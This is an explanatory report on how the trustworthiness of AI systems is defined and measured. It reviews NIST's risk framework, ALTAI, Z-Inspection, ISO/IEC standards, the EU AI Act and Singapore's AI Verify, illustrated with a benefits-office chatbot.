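# How to Measure the Trustworthiness of AI Systems: Existing Guidance and the Gaps Reported by Developers and Public Bodies

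## What it means to measure trustworthiness

The trustworthiness of an AI system is the degree to which it meets the justified expectations of those who depend on it, in a way that others can check. The word came into wide use in AI policy in 2019, when an expert group convened by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science, followed with its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023). Laws, standards and government policies now call for trustworthy AI, so someone has to show that a given system qualifies. This may be the developer, the organisation that builds an AI model or a product around one, or the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a public body that has bought it.

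### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, whether or not the system deserves it. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study of ChatGPT as a source of legal information, which used simulated cases and concluded that laypeople often trust it too much. People can also trust a system too little. In experiments from 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to choose between a statistical model and a human forecaster, after some of them had watched the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human.

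Even a well-designed survey of users measures their attitudes rather than the system's trustworthiness, and those attitudes may not be about the software. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, interviewed seven people who develop AI for decisions in fields such as medicine and finance, and seven people affected by such decisions. The developers easily distinguished trust from trustworthiness. Across both groups, trust depended more on the other people involved than on features of the system. The study is weak evidence, with only fourteen interviewees, some of them recruited through colleagues and friends. But if the pattern holds more widely, a patient's reported trust in a diagnostic tool partly reflects trust in the doctor.

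### What "verifiable" adds

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, publish a vocabulary titled *Trustworthiness* (TS 5723, 2022). It defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". According to a note, verifiable includes being measurable and demonstrable through objective evidence.

Suppose two benefits offices each run a chatbot that answers claimants' questions, and the answers are equally good. One office keeps logs, records which version of the software produced each answer, and lets an auditor rerun the tests. The other relies solely on the vendor's word. Claimants would notice no difference, but only the first chatbot fits the ISO/IEC definition. The distinction matters because the vendor's word is weak evidence. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that a company has a strong commercial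 reason not to advertise its product's limits.

Defining trustworthiness only as meeting expectations would let a vendor raise it by persuading customers to expect less. It would also make every chatbot untrustworthy if the public expected chatbots never to err. This is why the definition at the start of this section includes the word "justified". Measurement cannot settle which expectations are justified, so someone has to argue for them and write them down before testing begins.

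ISO/IEC also do not specify which properties matter, since that depends on the sector and the product. They give fifteen examples, including accuracy, availability, transparency and usability. Fairness and explainability, two common concerns in AI ethics, are not among them. BSI, the British standards body, lists the ISO/IEC document as current but under review.

### Two lists of seven

No single test can show whether a system "meets justified expectations", so frameworks divide trustworthiness into narrower properties, called characteristics, such as reliability, security or fairness. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's framework, lists seven characteristics, and the EU expert group's document lists seven "requirements". Both documents also describe tasks for an assessor, which NIST (2023) groups under the headings govern, map, measure and manage.

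| Subject | NIST, 2023 | EU expert group, 2019 | What the item mainly describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the job correctly | Valid and reliable | Technical robustness and safety | The system's behaviour |
| Not endangering people or property | Safe | Technical robustness and safety | The system's behaviour |
| Withstanding attack and disruption | Secure and resilient | Technical robustness and safety | The system's behaviour |
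| Personal information | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance | Both |
| Giving reasons for outputs | Explainable and interpretable | Transparency | The system's behaviour |
| Openness about the system | Accountable and transparent | Transparency | Mostly the organisation |
| Answering for the results | Accountable and transparent | Accountability | The organisation |
| Equal treatment | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Both |
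| Human control | No separate item | Human agency and oversight | Both |
| Effects on society and nature | No separate item | Societal and environmental well-being | The organisation and its surroundings |

Six of NIST's seven items clearly correspond to items on the European list, and the seventh, "valid and reliable", fits within technical robustness, where the expert group put accuracy and reliability. NIST ranks validity and reliability higher, as a necessary condition for everything else, because a secure, private and transparent system that gives wrong answers is still undesirable.

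Two items appear only in the European expert group's list. The first is human agency and oversight. NIST discusses human intervention as a means to safety, not as a separate requirement. The second is effects on society, democracy and the environment, although NIST's definition of safety covers danger to the environment. An assessor who uses only the NIST list could therefore finish without asking whether a caseworker can overrule the software.

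The last column of the table matters most for measurement. An assessor can test whether a system withstands attack, or compare its error rates for men and women. Accountability is different because it concerns who must answer for a bad decision and what happens to them if they do not. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, classifies robustness as technical, algorithmic fairness as socio-technical (it joins a property of the software to a social aim), and accountability as social. The report proposes metrics for the technical and socio-technical principles but not for the social ones, and notes that the boundaries between these categories are often unclear.

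Accountability has meanings on both sides of one of those boundaries. In one of the senses that ISO/IEC record, a computer system has accountability if people can trace each action to whoever or whatever performed it. An assessor can test this by picking fifty decisions at random and trying to trace them. In governance, accountability means an obligation to answer for one's activities. The evidence for that can also be objective, but it comes from contracts, job descriptions and complaint files rather than from running the model.

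The American list may change. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence". Results reported against "the NIST characteristics" should therefore give the version.

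### Five terms from measurement

Most characteristics are constructs, meaning properties that nobody can observe directly and that an assessor must infer from what is observable. The accuracy of the benefits chatbot is a construct because people can observe only its answers to particular questions.

A metric is a defined quantity, computed from observations, that is used as a proxy for a characteristic. For the chatbot, it might be the percentage of 500 test questions that it answers in line with the current benefit rules.

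Validity is how well a metric captures the property it is meant to capture. If all 500 questions come from the office's help page, but real claimants ask about lodgers, back pay and pending divorces, the percentage has low validity even if it is calculated carefully.

A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result. If one grader passes 91 per cent of a chatbot's answers and a second grader passes 78 per cent of the same answers, the measurement is not very reliable. Mehrotra and colleagues had the same problem when they classified research papers. Three of them independently coded a quarter of the papers, and their agreement was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. After about two months of discussion and recoding, it reached 0.91. The second figure slightly overstates the reliability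 of the coding, since people who have discussed their disagreements will agree more.

A threshold is the value of a metric at which someone accepts a system, rejects it or sends it for review. The benefits office might accept the chatbot at 95 per cent or above, reject it below 90, and ask a specialist to look at anything in between. NIST assigns the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. This is correct, because the data alone can't set a threshold, but it means the assessor has to justify the choice.

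The words "valid" and "reliable" can be confusing here because NIST applies them to the AI system, not to the measurement. NIST calls a system valid when objective evidence confirms that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use, and reliable when it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. A test on which a chatbot scores 60 per cent every time is a reliable measurement, even though the chatbot is too unreliable to depend on.

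### The model is not the system

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. People usually depend on a system, which combines the model with its instructions, data sources, filters, interface and any human checks. Two offices could license the same model and end up with chatbots of very different quality if one connects it to this year's benefit rules and the other to a copy from three years ago.

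Human checks can greatly change a system's error rate, even when the model stays the same. Suppose the model gets 5 answers in every 100 wrong, and a clerk reads each answer before it goes out and never spoils a right one. If the clerk catches four errors in five, 1 wrong answer in 100 goes out. If the clerk comes to trust the model, skims, and catches only one error in five, 4 go out. Misplaced trust in a system can therefore make it less trustworthy, in this case by quadrupling the number of wrong answers it sends out.

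The check can also supply information that the software lacks. Levene and colleagues describe diagnostic systems that offer an opinion on a scan, which a clinician then confirms or rejects, sometimes using medical records that the software never received. A test of the image model alone would miss that step. The paper also notes that a complete software system will most likely include parts that are not AI, but for simplicity it uses "AI system" to mean a single AI component. "The system" can therefore refer to quite different things in two evaluation reports, so it helps to check which components were active in each test.

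### The objection that machines cannot be trustworthy

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to call AI systems trustworthy. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust is more than reliance. People are disappointed when a clock stops, but they feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, because the friend could have cared and kept faith. Mark Ryan applied this argument to AI in 2020. He argued that software has no goodwill and cannot bear responsibility, so people can rely on it but cannot trust it, and that calling it trustworthy draws attention away from the developers and deployers who can be held to account. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the EU expert group, complained in 2019 that only humans can be trustworthy. The group's guidelines appeared the same month.

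Ordinary usage partly supports them. Levene and colleagues start from a definition of "trustworthy" as "able to be relied upon as honest, responsible and truthful", and it is hard to see what honesty would mean for a program that looks for tumours.

Trustworthiness can be measured without assuming that a system has motives or goodwill. The ISO/IEC definition mentions neither, and its notes apply the term to products, services and data as well as to organisations. An assessor who calls the chatbot trustworthy for questions about housing benefit is claiming that it performs to a stated level under stated conditions and that others can inspect the evidence. A critic who dislikes the word could replace it with "demonstrably reliable" without changing any of the tests.

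This reply works for the items that describe behaviour, but much less well for accountability. There the objectors are right that the question is about people, because no result from the chatbot can show that the benefits office will correct a wrong decision. The practical answer is to write two claims, one about what the system does and one about what a named organisation has undertaken to do, and to collect separate evidence for each. This also addresses Ryan's worry about responsibility, since the second claim identifies who made the commitment.

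### How rarely researchers measure it

Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed research on trustworthiness from two leading AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. They searched the proceedings from 2018 to 2025 for articles that use the word "trustworthiness", screened 235, and kept the 43 that try to define, measure or model it.

Of the 43 papers, only nine appear under measures of the system's actual properties, such as precision (the share of a system's positive findings that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). The reviewers describe two of those nine as analysing policies and legislation on explainability, not testing a system. Eighteen papers appear under questionnaires, interviews, or observation of whether people followed the system's advice. The reviewers conclude that the field conflates measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness.

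The papers also address some characteristics far more often than others. Transparency comes up in 21 of the 43 papers, accountability and explainability in 12 each, and safety and reliability in three each, although reliability is part of the characteristic that NIST treats as the foundation for all the others.

Some of this reflects where the reviewers looked. Their search missed engineers who publish attack tests or error rates at machine-learning and security conferences, or who never use the word "trustworthiness". The review is good evidence about two influential conferences but weaker evidence about AI research as a whole.

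In 34 of the 43 papers, the reviewers found no explicit verification or validation, meaning no confirmation from objective evidence or real use that the system had the property in question. Of the other nine, five used surveys, two used studies with domain experts, and one combined interviews with a survey. None of these eight is listed among the papers that measured the system's actual properties, so at most one of the 43 papers both measured those properties and reported a check of this kind. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the lack of checks to a shortage of real-world data and to how rarely researchers from different disciplines work together.

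## Choosing guidance that organises the work

Researchers rarely measure trustworthiness directly, so assessors can seldom find a ready-made method in their work. Most will start from a published framework instead. The best-known frameworks are process guidance. They set out which activities to carry out and document, but not which tests to run. Assessors are likely to come across four of them. NIST's framework covers risk management for any kind of AI. ALTAI is a checklist from the EU expert group, and Z-Inspection is a procedure in which a team of outside experts examines a system against that group's seven requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work.

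### NIST's framework and the Measure function

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary framework for organisations of any size in any sector. It divides the work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Under govern, an organisation decides who is responsible for AI risks and what policies they follow. Under map, it works out what a particular system is for and whom it might harm. Measure covers testing and tracking, and manage covers what the organisation does about the results. In *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that sets out these functions, NIST says that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and that organisations need not take them in order.

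Measure has 22 subcategories in four groups. The right-hand column below shows what the benefits office with the chatbot might have on file after working through each group.

| Group | What the organisation does | What the benefits office might have on file |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1 | Chooses metrics, reviews them regularly and brings in people who did not build the system | A list of risks, each with a metric or a reason for having none |
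| Measure 2 | Evaluates the system, mostly one trustworthiness characteristic at a time | Test questions, scores and a description of the test conditions |
| Measure 3 | Tracks risks over time and gives users a way to report problems and appeal | Monthly error counts and a log of complaints |
| Measure 4 | Asks users and experts in the field whether the measurements make sense | Notes from caseworkers who reviewed the test questions |

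Measuring starts from the risks the organisation found under map. Suppose the office found that the chatbot may misstate what people are owed and may discourage them from making claims they would win. Under subcategory 1.1, the office picks ways to measure these risks, starting with the most significant. NIST's *Measure* also requires that risks or characteristics "that will not – or cannot – be measured are properly documented".

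Risks the office cannot measure need different entries from risks it has chosen not to measure. The office cannot easily measure discouragement, because people who give up leave little trace in the logs. It could test the chatbot in Polish, but has decided not to spend the money. Readers of these entries might suggest a follow-up survey on discouragement, and they can dispute the budget for Polish testing. Without the entries, a reader of the final report could not tell whether a risk was never tested or was tested and found to be small.

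This may be the framework's most useful rule for an assessor, but it is weaker than it looks because NIST sets no limit on how much an organisation may leave unmeasured. An office that wrote "we will not measure fairness" and gave a reason would have met the wording of subcategory 1.1.

Measure 2 is the largest group, with 13 subcategories, some of which demand more than others. NIST expects an organisation to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and that it is safe, with any remaining risk within the organisation's chosen limit. For security, privacy and fairness, the organisation only has to examine or evaluate the matter and document the result. If the office finds and records that a claimant can trick the chatbot into revealing other people's addresses, it has done what the privacy item requires. The decision to repair or withdraw the chatbot falls under the Manage function.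 So when a vendor reports that it has "completed Measure", the assessor still needs to see the results.

An organisation that must demonstrate a property of its system, such as validity, still chooses how to test it. To show that the chatbot is valid, the office has to test it in conditions similar to real use and record how far the findings generalise, but it decides which questions to ask, how many to ask, and what score is good enough.

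Some subcategories provide a check on these choices. Under 1.2, the organisation regularly reviews whether its metrics are appropriate, considering reports of errors and effects on communities. Under 1.3, it involves independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. Caseworkers reading the chatbot's test questions might notice that none of them mentions lodgers. But internal experts are enough to meet 1.3, so a vendor can simply ask colleagues from another department, who may be as reluctant as the developers to delay a launch.

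NIST has not shown that its framework works. *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) leaves that evaluation to future NIST activities, including the question of how to measure "bottom-line improvements" in trustworthiness. In the meantime, it encourages users to check periodically whether the framework has helped them. The nine expected benefits it lists, such as an explicit process for go/no-go decisions and more capacity for testing, all concern how an organisation works and what it knows. The benefits office can reasonably expect better records, but not necessarily fewer wrong answers from its chatbot. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would not easily show whether the framework reduces such errors, because organisations that volunteer for a risk framework were probably more careful to begin with.

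NIST is also revising the framework, following the White House instruction of July 2025. The image accompanying NIST's announcement of the December 2026 draft, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, shows the same four functions, so Measure remains at least as a heading. NIST still publishes version 1.0, with a notice that a revision is in progress. The Playbook, a companion resource with advice on each subcategory, will change only after the framework does.

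For now, version 1.0 is the finished text. An assessor who intends to keep using an evaluation plan after the revision should first compare subcategories 2.11 (fairness and bias) and 2.12 (environmental impact) with the draft, because they are closest to the subjects that the White House told NIST to remove. Copying the full wording of each subcategory into the plan is also sensible, since a number such as "2.11" may refer to something else in the next version.

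### ALTAI, from question to answer

The EU expert group published its Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, or ALTAI, in 2020. It turns the group's seven requirements into questions that developers and deployers answer about their own systems. An online version converts the answers into a score for each requirement, plots the scores on a radar diagram (a chart with one spoke per requirement), and lists recommendations.

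One requirement, human agency and oversight, is that people can understand, supervise and overrule the system. A question under this requirement is whether the organisation has ensured a "stop button" or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. The benefits office checks the chatbot's control panel, finds a switch marked "offline", and answers yes. If it had answered no, the tool could have recommended that it deploy one.

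The answer establishes that somebody at the office believes a switch exists. To test human control, the assessor could ask the duty manager to take the chatbot offline on an ordinary afternoon and time how long it takes. Suppose it takes three hours because the only person with the password is on leave. The office's "yes" was honest, but in a real failure claimants would have kept receiving wrong answers for those three hours. ALTAI prompted a good question, but the assessor had to devise the test and would also have to decide how long a shutdown can acceptably take.

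*Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, 2026) describes how several people applied the checklist to the same product, a recommender that a Norwegian online marketplace for used goods had bought off the shelf. The recommender suggests items to shoppers based on data such as their browsing, earlier purchases and demographic characteristics. The three researchers work at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, and their combined expertise covered human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection. They practised on the questions about human agency and oversight, discussed where they had struggled, and then each completed the whole checklist alone. Two senior employees of the marketplace, a manager and a technical specialist, filled in a fourth copy together.

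The four sets of scores differed widely. On transparency, one researcher's answers gave a score of zero, the other two researchers' scores were in the middle of the range, and the company's was about 4. A buyer who saw only the company's diagram would have judged the product's transparency very differently from one who saw only the first researcher's. Societal and environmental well-being was one researcher's highest score, at roughly 3.5 to 4, but scored about 1 to 1.5 in the company's assessment. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that the scores had low reliability.

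The recommender scored low on technical robustness and safety in all four assessments. It may be weak in this area, or the scores may be low because the researchers had no security test results or performance evaluations. Someone who does not know whether a safeguard exists may well answer as though it does not. Since all four assessments lacked the same information, their agreement alone does not show that the recommender is weak.

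Part of the trouble was that the online tool has no "don't know" option, so the researchers had to guess. The company's senior staff also could not answer several questions about the recommender's internals because, as the technical lead put it, "we have bought standard off-the-shelf products". The company nevertheless gave itself the highest transparency score of the four. This is a little odd, although ALTAI's transparency questions also cover what an organisation tells its users.

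Tokas and colleagues separate two causes of disagreement. Assessors may have different information, which better documentation can reduce, or different values, which they can only state openly. Ambiguous questions also contributed. The study can't show how much each cause mattered, because the researchers deliberately did not ask the vendor for its internal documents, to reproduce the conditions buyers usually face. A useful follow-up would give the same people those documents and have them answer again. If their scores then moved closer together, missing information was the main problem.

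The recommendations were less useful than the questions. They were generic, and the tool did not show which answers had triggered them. For example, it advised deploying a stop button, which makes sense for an autonomous machine but is hard to interpret for a shopping site. The company called the checklist very thorough, but when the researchers asked whether the exercise had helped to evaluate the recommender's quality, it replied "Very little useful" and explained that the questions seemed aimed at firms that build their own algorithms.

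The four assessments of one product show that one person's ALTAI score shouldn't be reported as a finding about the system, though they are too few to show how much scores usually vary. Tokas and colleagues recommend using the checklist to structure a discussion, with a team that includes developers, deployers, experts in the field and, where possible, representatives of end users. In practice, each member could answer alone and separately record every "don't know", with the assumption behind the guess. The team would then meet to discuss their disagreements. The notes will probably be more useful than the diagram, since each "don't know" points to a document to request or a test to run.

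The researchers also recommend mapping each step of the customer's journey before starting, which helped them narrow the subject from the whole marketplace to the recommender. Their advice is based on a single case, and they didn't compare mapping with other ways of setting the scope. But a team that skips the mapping risks having one member assess the recommender while another assesses the marketplace.

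### Z-Inspection, or starting from the problem

Z-Inspection applies the same seven requirements but takes far more effort. The computer scientist Roberto Zicari and an international group of colleagues developed the procedure and described it in 2021. It has three phases. During set-up, the team checks for conflicts of interest and agrees with the system's owner on what it will examine. It then assesses the system by working through concrete use scenarios with specialists in fields such as medicine, law, ethics and machine learning. In the last phase, called resolve, the team makes recommendations and discusses trade-offs with the owner.

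In Z-Inspection, specialists first describe problems in their own words and only then assign them to the EU requirements. A checklist starts with the requirements, so a problem that fits none of its questions may never come up. Z-Inspection also makes it harder to complete an assessment just by ticking boxes, because someone has to describe what could go wrong, for whom, and on what evidence.

One of the group's first cases was a system at the emergency call centre in Copenhagen that monitors calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects signs of a cardiac arrest. On past calls, it had recognised about 84 per cent of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers had recognised about 73 per cent. Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues then ran a randomised trial, published in 2021, in which only some dispatchers saw the alerts. Among the confirmed cardiac arrests that the software had flagged, dispatchers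 recognised 93 per cent with an alert and 90 per cent without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

An assessor who had tested only the model would have reported a large improvement. The Z-Inspection team assessed the model and the dispatchers together, and considered whether dispatchers had good reason to act on an alert without an explanation. The team also noted that the training data probably did not cover enough languages, accents and voice patterns, which could make the software less dependable for some callers. The inspection left others to test this concern, which they could do by comparing detection rates across groups of callers, provided the centre has enough recordings from each group.

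In *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice*, Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023) review several inspections of systems used in healthcare and environmental monitoring. They found that high-level requirements are often very hard to apply to a specific system, and they recommend assessing a system throughout its life. Timing affects how much an inspection can change. When the group examined a tool for classifying skin lesions, the developers were still designing it and could easily act on criticism. The Copenhagen software already existed, so acting on similar criticism could have meant collecting new data and retraining the model.

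Z-Inspection would be hard for a small benefits office to carry out, because it needs specialists from several fields and a system owner willing to answer their questions. It produces a reasoned list of issues but no overall score, so a buyer cannot use it to rank two products. Its reliability is also largely unknown, because only one team examined each system in the published cases and nobody can say how many of the same issues a second team would have found. Most of the published accounts come from people who developed the procedure or took part in the inspections. They are good sources on how an inspection runs, but weaker evidence that it works better than a cheaper alternative.

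### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not cover the product

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. An AI management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to direct its AI work. To conform, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, consider how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, and audit itself. An annex lists 38 controls, one of which covers testing. The organisation writes a statement of applicability that lists the controls it applies and its reasons for leaving out the others.

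Unlike ALTAI or the NIST framework, this standard has an established system of outside certification. Certificates are issued by separate certification bodies rather than by ISO. Their auditors read the procedures, interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter surveillance audits in between.

The auditors check that the organisation has a working process for deciding what to measure and acting on the results. They do not rerun the tests, and the standard sets no maximum error rate. Suppose a vendor's procedure is to test every chatbot on 200 questions and release it if it answers at least 80 per cent correctly. One chatbot scores 81 per cent, and the auditors find the test report, the manager's signature and a plan for the next test all in order. They might question the pass mark if it seems too low given the vendor's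 own risk assessment, but the standard gives no higher figure, so the vendor can keep its certificate even though the chatbot got nearly one answer in five wrong.

The certification industry's rules reflect this distinction. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, bars their clients from putting the certification mark on a product or using it in any way that suggests the product conforms. Bodies that certify products work under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065. A company that advertises a chatbot as "ISO 42001 certified" is therefore claiming something the certificate does not cover.

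The certificate is still useful as independent evidence of what a named organisation has undertaken to do. An assessor should read its scope first, because a company can certify one division and leave out the team that built the product. The most useful documents to request next are the statement of applicability and the test reports for the version on sale. A certified vendor should have both, and if it refuses to share them, the assessor can learn very little about the chatbot from the certificate.

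### The case for process guidance and the case against

Process guidance fits almost any system. Subcategory 1.1 of NIST's framework, published in January 2023, applies in the same way to a chatbot, a fraud detector or a kind of system invented since then. A benefits office can therefore use one procedure for all its software and train its staff once.

It also assigns responsibility, which matters because measurement often fails for organisational reasons. For example, a vendor updates the model and nobody reruns the tests because nobody is responsible for doing so. A better metric would not fix this, but giving a named person a written duty to rerun the tests might.

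Assessors can combine the four kinds of guidance, though few need all of them. A small deployer could base its plan on the NIST functions, use ALTAI's questions to look for risks it has missed, and ask its vendor for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence about the vendor's organisation. An assessment as extensive as Z-Inspection makes more sense where errors could kill people, or where the people affected and the people in charge disagree about the system's purpose.

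The main objection to process guidance is that two organisations can both follow it and measure different things. Suppose two offices run identical copies of the chatbot. One tests it on 500 questions from its own help page, and the chatbot gets 470 right, or 94 per cent. The other takes 300 questions from real conversations and has a specialist mark an answer wrong if it leaves out a condition that matters. The chatbot gets 237 right, or 79 per cent. Both offices choose a metric, document the test set, consult a caseworker and write down what they did not measure. An official who compared the two reports would conclude that the first office had the better chatbot, although the 15-point gap comes entirely from the tests.

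Different uses need different tests, so it is reasonable for process guidance to let an office choose its own tests when it is deciding about its own system. This flexibility works poorly when a buyer has to choose between vendors, or a regulator has to compare offices that do the same work. In those situations it also discourages honest testing, because the office that tests more honestly has a worse score to publish. Following the process more carefully doesn't solve this problem, so someone with authority over both offices, or a buyer with enough bargaining power, has to specify the test.

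## Choosing guidance that specifies tests

The two benefits offices could compare their chatbots if both ran the same test. Someone would have to specify the property it measures, the metric, the test questions and the pass mark. Test guidance, meaning guidance that names tests, metrics or test software, usually specifies the property and sometimes the metric. It seldom supplies test questions and almost never a pass mark.

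### International standards

ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) is a quality model for AI systems, which means it divides quality into characteristics and divides those into narrower sub-characteristics. Most of these come from ISO/IEC 25010, the 2011 model for ordinary software. For AI, ISO/IEC 25059 adds robustness under reliability, and transparency and user controllability under usability. Under security it adds intervenability, which is how well an operator can step in to prevent harm. Fairness is not listed separately and falls under "societal and ethical risk mitigation".

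The guidance also redefines correctness. An ordinary program that adds up a claimant's income wrongly has a bug, but a machine-learning model will get some cases wrong even when it works as designed, so an evaluator has to measure how often it does.

A companion guide, ISO/IEC TS 25058 (2024), explains how to evaluate a system against the tree. It sets no pass marks, so evaluators derive acceptable values from each system's requirements, and two evaluators with different requirements can reach different verdicts on the same product. The tree is most useful for finding gaps. For example, an office that had tested only the chatbot's answers would see "intervenability" in the tree and realise that it had never tried to switch the chatbot off.

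A contract that refers to these characteristics should give the year of the standard. ISO and the IEC made safety a separate characteristic when they revised the underlying software model in 2023, but it is not one in the product model of the 2023 AI standard.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers testing itself. Its overview, TS 42119-2 (2025), adapts an older set of software-testing standards to AI. It explains how to plan tests around risks and how testing data or a model differs from testing a complete system. In late 2025, ISO and the IEC were still drafting parts on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and on systems that generate text from prompts. The part on text generation would be the closest match for the benefits chatbot. Using the overview will make two offices' test plans look more alike, but it won't make their test questions more similar.

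### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include software that a public authority uses to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. A chatbot that only explains the benefit rules probably isn't high-risk, but this is less clear if it tells people whether to apply.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it for as long as the system is in use. The system must cope with errors, faults and attacks such as tampering with its training data. The article sets no numerical thresholds, but the provider (roughly, the developer) must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. This gives an assessor a specific claim to check, which most vendors do not currently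 provide.

Article 9 also requires the provider to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The provider can still choose a low threshold, but it can't set the threshold at 80 per cent after seeing the system score 81.

The legislators knew that measurement methods were lacking. Article 15 requires the European Commission to work with metrology bodies, which specialise in measurement, to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. In the meantime, most providers of systems on the high-risk list assess those systems themselves. Outside bodies check some biometric systems and many products, such as medical devices, that already needed an outside check under other EU laws.

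### Harmonised standards and the new dates

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the request of the European Commission, which has asked for standards on accuracy and robustness, among other subjects. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether a published standard accurately reflects the law, then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements only after that citation.

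The work has run late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary shortcut that lets a draft skip the final vote if it does well in the national consultation. Drafters then address any consultation comments in the next version. The first editions may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out, so a careful assessor would look for the comments as well as the standard.

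The first major result was EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology policy, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and calls it a harmonised standard. A provider should check that the Official Journal cites it before relying on it for a presumption of conformity. Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 covers how a provider runs its organisation, so it doesn't specify how accurate a benefits tool has to be.

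The draft standard prEN 18229-2 covers accuracy and robustness. Its entry in the Serbian standards catalogue, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes "high-level horizontal requirements", which apply across all sectors, and a method for adapting them to particular applications. A document that has to suit both exam marking and border control is unlikely to include an error rate for either. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, also lists the standard on risk management as still in development, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the planned publication date for the one on cybersecurity.

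The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, reports that the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, which include the benefits tool. For AI built into regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation. Until the relevant date, an assessor can use Article 15 as a template for a purchase contract, but should not report that a system "complies" with requirements that do not yet apply.

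### AI Verify and the pilot in Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched AI Verify in 2022 and made the software open source the following year through the AI Verify Foundation. AI Verify covers eleven principles, most of which also appear in the NIST or EU lists. Unlike ALTAI, it combines a questionnaire with software that runs tests.

The questionnaire consists of process checks, for which the organisation states whether it has taken a given step and cites the documents that show it. The technical tests cover only fairness, explainability and robustness. The user loads a model and a test dataset, and the software computes the metrics. The original toolkit works with models that sort cases into classes or predict a number, so it is better suited to a claims-assessment tool than to a chatbot.

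A process check for fairness covers whether the organisation had a strategy for choosing a fairness metric that fits the system's purpose. The technical test then computes the metric. Suppose an office decides that the worst mistake is to turn away someone who is eligible, and finds that its tool turns away 4 per cent of eligible men and 9 per cent of eligible women. The office needs the test to find this gap, and the process check to confirm that it had a sound reason for measuring this error.

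AI Verify does not specify whether a gap of five points is acceptable. The Foundation sets no ethical standards, and the final report does not give a pass or fail result. The organisation can run the whole assessment itself, so a buyer who receives an AI Verify report should ask who chose the test data. For accountability and the other principles without technical tests, the report can be no more reliable than the documents it is based on.

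Chatbots needed a different approach, so in early 2025 the Foundation and the Authority started the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Most published tests of generative AI examine models, but the organisers wanted to see what happens when someone tests a complete application, with its own data and users.

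The participants found that deciding what to test was a large part of the work, because the important risks depended on the application. A general benchmark of legal knowledge would show little about whether the benefits chatbot handles questions about lodgers correctly. Nobody had suitable test data, so people had to write realistic and awkward cases, often with help from a language model. So an office planning its first evaluation should probably spend most of its budget on preparing questions rather than running them.

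Another lesson was to look at the steps inside an application as well as its final output. The benefits chatbot first looks up a rule and then writes an answer. If it gives a claimant the wrong savings limit, it may have found an out-of-date rule or misread the right one. The final answer looks the same in both cases, but the repairs are different. The tester can work out which repair is needed by reading a log of the retrieved text.

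The testers also used language models to mark outputs, since people cannot read thousands of answers. The organisers advised using these automated judges with caution and checking them against human markers. An office could have two caseworkers mark 100 answers, compare their marks with the automated judge's, and use the judge for the remaining answers only if the marks agree well enough.

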